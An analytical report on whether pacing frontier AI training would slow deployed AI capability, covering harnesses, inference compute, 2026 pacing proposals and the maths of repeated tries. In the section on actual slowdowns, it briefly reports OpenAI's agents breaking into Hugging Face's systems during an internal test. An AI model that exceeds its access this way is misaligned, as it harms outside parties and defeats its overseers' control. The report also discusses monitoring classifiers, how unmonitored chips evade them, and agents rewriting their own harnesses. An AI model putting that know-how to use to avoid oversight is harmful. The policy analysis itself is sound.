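# Can slowing the training of frontier AI models slow the growth of deployed AI capability when harnesses and tools supply more of it?

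## What makes up the capability of a deployed AI system

An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. Frontier models are the most capable models of their day, and a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train most of them. People almost always use a model as part of a system, in which other software passes text to the model, acts on its output and shows the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications.

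Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. That measures training, which is only one source of a deployed system's capability. How much such a limit would slow deployed AI depends on what the other sources are and how fast they can improve independently of training.

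### One bug fix

Suppose an automated test, a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should, reports an error, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the problem. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li et al., 2026) shows such a run with Qwen Code, an open-source agent. The agent runs the test to confirm the failure, opens the relevant files, and keeps editing the code and rerunning the tests until they all pass.

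The work behind those few steps began many months earlier with pretraining, the first and usually largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, pretrained a model with about a trillion weights on 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages, books, academic papers, code, images and sound, according to its technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). To predict the next line of a program well, a model has to learn a lot about how programs work, and the agent's knowledge of programming languages and error messages comes largely from this stage.

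Only a well-funded developer can change this layer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. The length of training runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical ceiling of roughly nine months around 2027.

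The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final pretraining and post-training runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, machine-generated training data and other research.

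After pretraining alone, a model can continue text but does not reliably carry out requests. Post-training is all the training after pretraining that changes the weights. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as good bug fixes. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm shifts the weights toward the attempts that score well. For coding, the score can come from tests much like the programmer's. At each step of Xiaomi's RL run, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts in all. The run cost $2.6 million and raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a standard set of software engineering tasks (a benchmark), from 58.4 to 72.6. That is a lot of improvement for the money, but the $2.6 million covered only the last stage of training, which followed pretraining on 30 trillion tokens and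 then a stage of training on agents' work.

Post-training can be much smaller than this. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, reports about 35,000 chip-hours of continued pretraining, 17,000 of fine-tuning and just 763 for the RL run behind the release. On 64 chips, 763 chip-hours is about half a day. These figures leave out discarded runs and experiments, which matter a great deal at the frontier. Epoch AI describes post-training as hard to scale up because it requires a lot of testing and good data that takes people time to design and collect. A model's owner can do this work, and so can anyone else with enough chips if the owner has published the weights.

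Inference compute is the computing power spent running a trained model. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and writing more of them often helps on hard problems, so a user who picks a higher effort setting can immediately get a more capable system from the same weights. The extra compute has to be paid for again on every task. On one set of benchmark tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 a task in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026).

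A language model outputs only text, so it needs other software to run a test. The harness, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a working loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and other material and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

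The harness also manages memory, because the model's weights do not change during a job. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call. When a long job nears that limit, Codex replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version and continues.

The consultancy Thoughtworks defines the harness as everything between the model and the work, and estimates that a small team can change one in an afternoon. The code of OpenAI's Codex harness is public, so outside teams can change it too. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found in paired runs that a different harness can change the outcome even when the weights and tasks are identical. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five open-source harnesses each averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. But new versions are not necessarily better. When the researchers ran 35 successive versions of Qwen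 Code with one unchanged model, the share of bugs fixed did not rise significantly.

The harness also strongly affects the price. Suppose the fix takes 40 calls, starts from 10,000 tokens of instructions and grows by 1,500 tokens a call, of which the model writes 500. Each call resends the whole conversation, so the input adds up to about 1.57 million tokens over the job. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Sol as $10 per million tokens of output and $2 per million tokens of ordinary input. It lists only $0.20 per million for input that the provider has already processed and stored, after a first charge of $2.50 per million for storing it. The fix costs about 67 cents if the harness keeps the beginning of every prompt identical, so that the provider can reuse its earlier work, and about $3.34 if it doesn't.

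People can change what goes into the prompt without changing the harness's code. Codex adds general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's standing instructions and the name of the folder it is working in. Our programmer might keep her standing instructions in a text file, with the command for running the tests and the name of a folder to leave alone. Editing this file takes her a few minutes and costs almost nothing. As the job proceeds, Codex also adds material it retrieves, such as source files, an error log and perhaps a page of documentation from a web search.

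Finally, the fix depended on a digital environment that is part of neither the model nor the harness. Somebody had written the test, and without it the same agent would have had no such clear signal that the bug was gone. The environment also includes documentation, databases and the interfaces that let one program use another. Whoever maintains these can change them. Adding a test may take an hour, while reworking a hospital's records so that agents can search them safely might take years.

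### Which changes reach the weights

Pretraining, fine-tuning and RL all change a model's weights, while extra inference compute, a new harness, better instructions and a tidier environment get more out of a model whose weights are fixed. People often lump RL and harnesses together as "not pretraining". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to this when it attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training techniques and extra computing power at the time of use, rather than to larger models and more initial training. The statement is reasonable, but it groups a training method with a way of running a finished model.

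In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts data held out from its training (lower is better). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the figure had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The small size of the held-out data set may partly explain why the loss changed so little. Even taken at face value, though, the result is not evidence that AI advances without new training, because developers train models to reason, largely through reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. A limit on pretraining alone would still have allowed this training, whereas a limit on all frontier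 training would have prevented much of it.

The layers are distinct in principle but overlap in practice. In Xiaomi's RL run, 43.8% of the cost went on running the model to produce attempts, 12.7% on grading them and only 43.5% on updating the weights. The model also trained inside a mixture of harnesses, so harnesses helped to shape its weights, although they don't change the weights in use. Adding a harness to a fixed model requires none of this training, which makes it cheaper and faster. The argument that a limit on training would shift progress to harnesses and tools is based on that difference.

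### What deployed capability is

Deployed capability is what AI systems in use can accomplish with their harnesses, tools and inference compute. A company's best internal model may be well ahead of it. thezvi notes a further drop in pretraining loss between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next, internal model. Staff may use such a model inside the company, but a bank or a hospital cannot use it until release. Because of this delay, customers may keep receiving new models for some time after a limit on training begins, since the limit would not affect models that have already finished training.

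A benchmark score also differs from deployed capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall capability index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. The programmer with the failing test would care about the software engineering scores. Even those might mislead her, because systems often do worse in real work than in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this pattern the evaluation gap.

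Adoption is distinct from capability. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that token use had grown more than 25-fold in a year as prices fell. If a million more programmers start using the same agent to fix the same kind of bug, the economic effect may be large, but the agent can't do anything it couldn't do before.

### The question

If pretraining, or all frontier training, slows by a given amount, how much does the growth of deployed capability slow over one year and over five?

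As an invented example, suppose deployed capability grows by 10 units a year, with 6 coming from new weights and 4 from everything else. Halving the contribution of new weights would reduce growth to 7 units, a slowdown of 30%. Stopping new weights entirely would reduce it to 4 units, a slowdown of 60%. Growth continues in both cases, and any experiment in which a better harness raises a fixed model's score supports the claim that growth would continue. It is much harder to show that growth would not slow, because the other sources would have to make up the whole loss, raising their contribution from 4 units to 7 in the first case and from 4 to 10 in the second.

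The sum also assumes that the two contributions are independent, which is disputed. A better harness may add more capability when the model inside it is better, in which case the 4 units would shrink as new models stopped arriving. Alternatively, engineers who can no longer train larger models may work on harnesses instead, and the 4 units would grow. The effect of a limit on training also depends on the time span. Over one year, the release of models that have already been trained could hide most of the effect. Over five years, those models run out, and the effect depends on how long people can keep improving the harnesses and tools around weights that improve slowly or not at all.

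## What the pacing proposals would limit

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to the science magazine Nautilus. The proposals of 2026 are more varied. Some would restrict reinforcement learning or the use of AI in AI research, others would restrict the supply of chips, and the year's best-known document does not restrict anything yet. The objection that progress would move to harnesses and tools applies only to proposals that don't limit them.

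*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference as separate powers that a government might need. It argues that once someone has trained a dangerous model, limits on training become less relevant and governments have to focus on inference. A government that wanted to restrict harnesses would probably also have to do so by restricting inference, because a harness has an effect only when someone runs a model.

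### A letter and two short pauses

In early June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, should decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

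Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Pachocki of OpenAI. According to a first-evening tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

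The signatories asked for preparation and did not have to believe that the time to slow down had come. They also did not have to agree on a method, so the statement does not specify which layer of an AI system a government should restrict. The phrase "automated AI development" suggests a target wider than pretraining, because AI agents that do research can rewrite a harness as well as write training code and run experiments.

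Actual slowdowns followed within weeks, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it trained and evaluated models at smaller scale. OpenAI was also being cautious because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, then an upcoming model, might cross its threshold for critical cybersecurity capability.

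OpenAI also restricted some inference. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters when they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited, more secure code execution fairly quickly, then checked the other workloads one by one. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to safer environments. The company also added monitoring that takes up roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, which will continue to slow tool-using research after the pauses end.

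OpenAI stopped RL and the tool-using runs that researchers need to test harnesses, but it did not announce a pause in pretraining. For a few weeks, the company probably had less freedom to improve harnesses in its research clusters than to pretrain. Its customers could still build whatever they liked around the models already on sale.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company had also been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Some product engineers build harnesses, so the transfer may have slowed harness development too, although that was not its purpose.

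Neither pause can have deprived users of much. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI went on to release Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could then enforce.

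### Limits on speed

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first long essay on the subject, that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

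He proposed three steps to get there. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance.

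Evaluators inside a company make it possible to check a promise to slow down, but they do not slow anything by themselves. With an employee's access, they could see work on harnesses as easily as work on training. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. As described there, the Accord is about oversight and does not cap any particular kind of training.

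The second essay, from November, outlines legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds the next. In September, Amodei had named AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main reason progress had sped up since the summer. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

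Unlike a limit on training, a speed limit on self-improvement could slow improvements to harnesses as well as weights, because agents that do AI research work on every layer. Much would depend on how the law defined self-improvement. If it counted only new models, it would not cover an agent that rewrote its own harness every night, even if the agent became much more capable as a result. Human engineers could keep improving harnesses whether or not the definition included harness changes.

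No government has taken up compulsory pacing so far. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September, President Trump called it a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk. Nautilus reported later in the autumn that the US and Chinese governments had both refused to slow AI through regulation.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, says US regulation may instead be heading toward longer safety testing before release. The article does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before. If testing delayed every release by six months, deployed capability would fall six months behind where it would have been, then grow at the old rate. Engineers could also use the six months to fit a harness to the new model, so that it performs better at release.

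### Dividing up the computing power

The most detailed domestic proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In August the group published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of options it calls tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers and would have to leave any remaining chips idle.

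A milder version would let training resume under quotas. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, with the results and most of the code published so that no company could secretly use this share to get ahead. Suppose a company now divides 100,000 chips equally between its customers and its own research. Under the quotas, at least 70,000 chips would serve customers and at least 25,000 would do safety research. At most 5,000 would remain for capability research, down tenfold from 50,000. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by about as much as another 5% of the chips would, which makes the effective cut fivefold.

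The quotas cover pretraining, RL and experiments together, so a company would gain nothing by moving chips from one of these to another. But some of the compute removed from training would go to inference, giving customers 40% more computing power in this example. Customers, including firms that build harnesses around other companies' models, could use it for longer reasoning or more attempts at each task.

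AI Futures Project acknowledges that even during a full pause, people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and that companies might produce training data for later use. To keep companies from covertly doing research through their customers, the group would forbid them to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It proposes no restriction on harnesses themselves.

Another option would restrict the models used for AI research rather than the chips. Companies could use a model for this research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. Auditors would have to decide which work counts as AI research, and work on harnesses is an awkward case. If it counted, OpenAI would have to improve Codex with a model at least nine months old, while a start-up could buy access to OpenAI's newest model and use it to write a rival harness.

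The group prefers a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government might require the company to keep it below, for example, 1% a month. The ceiling would apply to risk from any layer. If a new harness made an existing model much more dangerous, the estimate should go up and the company would have to respond, whether or not it had trained anything. This is also the hardest rule to carry out, because assessors would have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure well, under pressure from the companies they assess.

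AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up. Purely domestic pacing could therefore work for only about a year, and a five-year slowdown would need an international agreement.

### Stopping training with chips and treaties

In early October, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford proposed a "hardwired pause." Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which lack certain operations that training needs. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. The pause would last about ten years, and the plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is doing the same.

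The proposal depends on only a few companies being able to make the necessary equipment. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it relies on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss, as three of the researchers wrote in Mint. Governments would have to register and monitor the older chips, then phase them out as inference-only chips became available. Some of the new chips could have an approved model's weights built into their circuits.

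Such a pause would stop large-scale RL along with pretraining. In a run like Xiaomi's, an inference-only chip could produce the model's attempts at each task but could not practically update the weights. Fine-tuning would be impossible on a chip with the weights built in.

Small training runs would be much harder to prevent while the older chips last. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, or roughly 300 to 400 million chip-hours. The RL run behind the Indian-language model described earlier took 763 chip-hours. If the chips were comparable, the Astra cluster could do that much work in about half a minute. The Berkeley professors concede in Mint that nobody may be able to detect a small model being trained on a single computer. Their plan is meant to catch projects that need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

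The plan would not restrict harnesses at all, and it might even help the people who build them. Chips designed for one model already exist, but they are a poor investment when a better model comes out every few months. A pause would remove that problem, so inference on the approved models could become faster and cheaper. Engineers could also spend years learning how an unchanging model behaves. Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips would rule out recursive self-improvement "through training of new models". The qualifier is needed because agents could still improve the software around themselves.

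This plan comes closest to the hypothetical case in which there are no new weights and growth falls from 10 units a year to 4. The question for this report is then whether growth would stay at 4 units a year for a decade.

The AI Futures Project's international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a scenario that pauses training and sets rules for restarting it. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, declare their computing infrastructure, and join the rest of the world in pausing all new training runs. Training resumes after long negotiations, on condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a later pause in frontier development, from 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, until 2040. Inspectors count chips during the pause, and companies may train only in audited clusters.

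Plan A's main tool for controlling research is openness. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that everyone should be able to see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design. Anyone should also be able to run the experiments that a company's researchers can run, including fine-tuning. Governments could then discuss research that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it. The AI Futures Project expects openness to discourage work on capabilities, because a company would pay for a discovery and its rivals would get it for nothing. This seems plausible for expensive research but less convincing for a cheap improvement to a harness, which a small firm might make for its own use and everyone could copy once it was public.

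Computing power would also keep growing during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats this growth as a danger because a secret project could catch up sooner with the most capable models, whose development had been paused. The same growth would give honest users more inference compute each year to run the same models.

A moratorium on building new data centres would restrict the growth of inference as well as training, because both need somewhere to put the chips. It is the only measure here that would make inference scarcer for everyone. But companies could keep training in their existing data centres, and a local ban might only move construction elsewhere. With a fixed number of chips, each company would still choose how many to move from serving customers to training its next model.

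Political support for such bans arose separately from the pacing proposals. Jasmine Sun, a writer who took part in the September discussion at ChinaTalk, recalled that in mid-August people were very angry about data centres, while the Hugging Face incident was only starting to attract attention. The two concerns later merged. A moratorium that grew out of opposition to data centres might slow AI considerably even if nobody designed it to pace the frontier.

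### Algorithms, fine-tuning and harnesses

Stricter agreements could try to restrict research directly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might enforce such a rule. They could use automatic classifiers to check everything that passes through a model, including prompts, tool use and outputs, for forbidden research. They could also review the data that companies use for training. However, both methods work only on chips that the inspectors know about. Inference needs relatively few chips, so a secret cluster could do forbidden research unless inspectors monitored virtually all chips. Its owners might then apply the results in a larger training run elsewhere.

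Monitoring of this depth could in principle catch agents that work on harnesses, but the classifier would have to tell forbidden harness work from ordinary programming. Improving how a hospital's software stores notes and calls other programs is much the same work as improving a harness's memory and tools. People can also write a harness by hand, and Thoughtworks estimates that a small team can change one in an afternoon, which suggests that an inspector would find little evidence of the work.

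None of the plans described here directly restricts work on harnesses, and their supporters often present the freedom to keep using existing models as an advantage. 80,000 Hours says that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT and businesses could keep finding new uses for it. On this view, better harnesses help make a slowdown bearable.

None of the plans limits pretraining alone. Pachocki's November proposal comes closest, because it would tie common limits partly to pretraining loss. Most of the others would also restrict RL, or all the computing power a company uses for research. Under those plans, a company could not make up for slower pretraining with more RL, which is what OpenAI did between 2023 and 2025, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its loss figures. The company would have to rely on harnesses, tools and inference compute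 instead.

| Plan | What it limits | What it leaves free | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing yet; requests tools to pace automated AI development | Every layer | Nobody | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it |
| OpenAI's slowdown, August | RL; research inference with code or internet tools | Pretraining; customers' inference and harnesses | OpenAI | Two-week RL pause over; Astra released |
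| Anthropic's pause, summer | Training of unreleased models | Customers' inference and harnesses | Anthropic | Over after several weeks |
| Amodei's essays, September and November | The pace of frontier progress, especially AI research by AI | Training and harness work at a slower pace | Frontier companies, if legislators agree | Outline for legislation; evaluators at work in Anthropic |
| White House Accord | No particular layer; advocates steps like embedded evaluators | Every layer, under more oversight | Addressed to the whole industry | Issued |
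| Pachocki's common limits, November | Partly pretraining, through pretraining loss | Depends on the other measures | Frontier companies that agree | Proposal |
| AI Futures Project's compute quotas, August | Pretraining, RL and research, through their share of chips | Customers' inference; harness work | US frontier companies | Tentative proposal |
| AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, August | AI research that uses the newest models | Training; inference; outside firms' harnesses | US frontier companies | Tentative proposal |
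| Hardwired pause, October | Pretraining and large-scale RL, through the supply of chips | Inference on approved models; harness work | The US, China and any states that join | Working paper |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | At first all new training runs; later, unaudited training and secret research | Inference; harness work; public research | The US and China, then other countries | Scenario; no agreement |
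| Data-centre moratoria | Growth of computing power for training and inference | Training in existing data centres; harness work | Builders wherever a ban applies | Under political debate |

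## The case that progress would move to harnesses and tools

If governments limit training but not harnesses, people can keep improving deployed AI by working on whatever the limit does not cover. Charlie Guthmann's *Moratoriums Only Freeze Half the Stack*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026, applies this argument to moratoria. The "stack" is the set of layers that make up an AI system.

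The argument is that a limit on training will slow deployed capability less than it appears to, because training supplies only some of the layers that give a deployed system its capability. Other layers, such as the harness, the instructions and the digital environment, are young technologies with a lot of room to improve. Improving them takes little computing power, and the results are code, text and ideas, which no government can embargo. If a law limits training, money and talent will move to the layers it leaves free.

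People who worry about this don't necessarily oppose slowing down. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned of a "partial pause", a ban on large training runs that might leave post-training, algorithms and hardware supply free to advance. Once the ban ended, progress could be much faster than if there had never been one.

Few people dispute that capability has several layers. Even Pachocki concedes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that step-by-step reasoning greatly raises a model's capabilities without reducing its pretraining loss. The other steps in the argument are more doubtful.

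### How much room the other layers have

Nobody has spent long enough with a current model to know how much it can do. Thousands of researchers worked for years with ResNet-50, an image-recognition model from 2015, and BERT, a language model from 2018, but companies now replace their flagship models within months, so few people have a reason to spend two years learning to use one well. The public had no reasoning models until late 2024, and other improvements of that size may still be undiscovered. On this view, nobody can rule out that today's models could do a large share of office work after a few years of better prompting, harnesses and fine-tuning.

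This is hard to refute, but we don't know where the ceiling is, and it could be low. Reasoning models are also an awkward example, because they depended on new training with RL.

Businesses have not made full use of the models they have. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025. Agent use was still below 10% in almost every function. 80,000 Hours, which wants a slowdown, thinks today's models could transform science, medicine and the economy.

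Part of this gap is in capability, because connecting models to private data lets them do more. For example, an agent that can search a company's contracts can do jobs it couldn't do otherwise. But much of the gap is only in adoption.

Those who expect progress to move to these layers acknowledge that the biggest gains may come first and that the returns to better prompting may already be flattening. Harnesses, instructions and checking tools might together make a fixed model two or three times as effective, but not ten times. This is a guess, and effectiveness has no agreed unit, but the limit affects how much of a pause these gains could cover. If effectiveness grew by 40% a year, it would reach that limit in about 2 to 3.25 years. Growth could therefore continue through most of a short pause, but little would be left for the end of a five-year one.

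Teams of agents that divide up a job might add more capability, but in practice they are often chaotic and may not work well until the models inside them are smarter. If so, a limit on training would hold back this kind of harness too.

The gains from inference compute are similarly uncertain. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in late 2024 that using more of it could bring rapid gains in the short term, but that the gains would be unpredictable and vary greatly between domains. The arithmetic of repeated tries explains much of the variation between domains.

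### Buying success with repeated tries

It is often much cheaper to check an answer than to produce one. Suppose a model solves a problem with chance *p* on each try, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct solution. Each try fails with chance 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

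If a model has a 50% chance of success on each try, two tries give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, for at most twice the price. A user with a good checker can therefore match, today, a new model that would succeed 75% of the time on its first try. In cases like this, users can cheaply make up for not having a better model by paying for more tries.

It gets expensive as *p* falls. At $3.69 a try, the benchmark price given earlier for Claude Fable 5.1, success would cost roughly these amounts.

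| Chance of success per try | Tries for even odds | Tries for a 95% chance | Price of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | $4 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | $26 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | $255 |
| 0.1% | 693 | about 3,000 | about $2,600 |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 | about 30,000 | about $25,600 |

When *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds, is small, a model needs about 0.69/*p* tries for an even chance of solving a problem. A new model that raised *p* from 0.01% to 1% would cut the price of reaching those odds a hundredfold. During a pause in training, users would keep paying the higher price, which for many problems is more than the solution is worth. If *p* is zero, more tries don't help.

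Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated tries on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one try each and 56% with 250. The best single-try result at the time was 43%. With five tries, the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one try in the same harness, at less than a third of the price.

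These results are good evidence that spending can make up for a weaker model. But they depended on an unusually good way to check answers, because a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the project's own tests. A programmer with a new bug often has no test that could identify the right fix.

The gain was also much smaller than the formula gives when every problem is equally hard. If the model had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on each try, ten tries would solve 82% of them and 250 would solve practically all. But the 15.9% is an average over problems that the model solves fairly often and problems that it almost never solves.

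*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, succeeded on an average of 27% of its tries at 128 maths problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them. Ten tries actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. A second model, Gemma-7B, mostly struggled with the same problems (the two models' success rates had a correlation of 0.80 across problems), so adding it would help less than one might hope.

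Training can determine whether *p* is small or zero. Brown and colleagues gave the small Pythia models 10,000 tries at each problem in a competitive programming set, and the models solved none. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. If so, even a perfect checker and a huge inference budget could not have made up for it.

Most checkers are imperfect, which adds another limit. Suppose a checker accepts a correct answer with chance *t* and a wrong answer with chance *f*, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. A try is both correct and accepted with chance *a* = *tp*, and it is accepted at all with chance *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct answer after *k* tries is

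(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*)

More tries bring this chance closer to *a*/*s* but never above it. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, the limit is 95% at *p* = 0.5 but only 17% at *p* = 0.01, because about five wrong answers then pass for every correct one. At *p* = 0.01, 69 tries would give a 50% chance with a perfect checker but only 17% with this one, and another thousand tries would add almost nothing.

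*p* is lowest on the hardest problems, so those problems need the best checkers. But *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that the checkers available for most coding and reasoning tasks are software tests and AI judges, and that both pass some wrong answers. Using more judges may not help much, since Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one maths benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

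Without a checker, a system can submit its most common answer or use a second model to score its answers. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of tries on maths problems from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share that the system got right using either selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best, because it often failed to pick out the correct answers it had produced. Much legal and business advice probably resembles this case more than it resembles fixing bugs.

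Formal mathematics is at the other extreme, because the proof checker Lean verifies every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models the same harness and 68 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of up to $300 per problem for each model. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four models solved none. Even if Astra spent its whole budget, each solution cost only about $10,000. Bloom chose the problems because a solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

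The other models had the same money and the same checker, so the difference came from the models, though the others may still have had some chance. A model with a 1% chance on each problem would fail all 68 about half the time, and more money might eventually have bought it a proof. A success rate across many problems doesn't show whether more tries would solve a particular one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that AI attempts in an earlier database succeeded 1–2% of the time, mostly on easier problems, so we can't assume that 69 tries would give even odds on each of the others.

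Pachocki says OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before groundbreaking results began to appear. The results came after the company upgraded to a model with a lower pretraining loss. It looks as if *p* rose from almost zero to a level where repeated tries could succeed. Mowshowitz cautions that many other things were improving at the same time, so the lower loss may not have been the cause.

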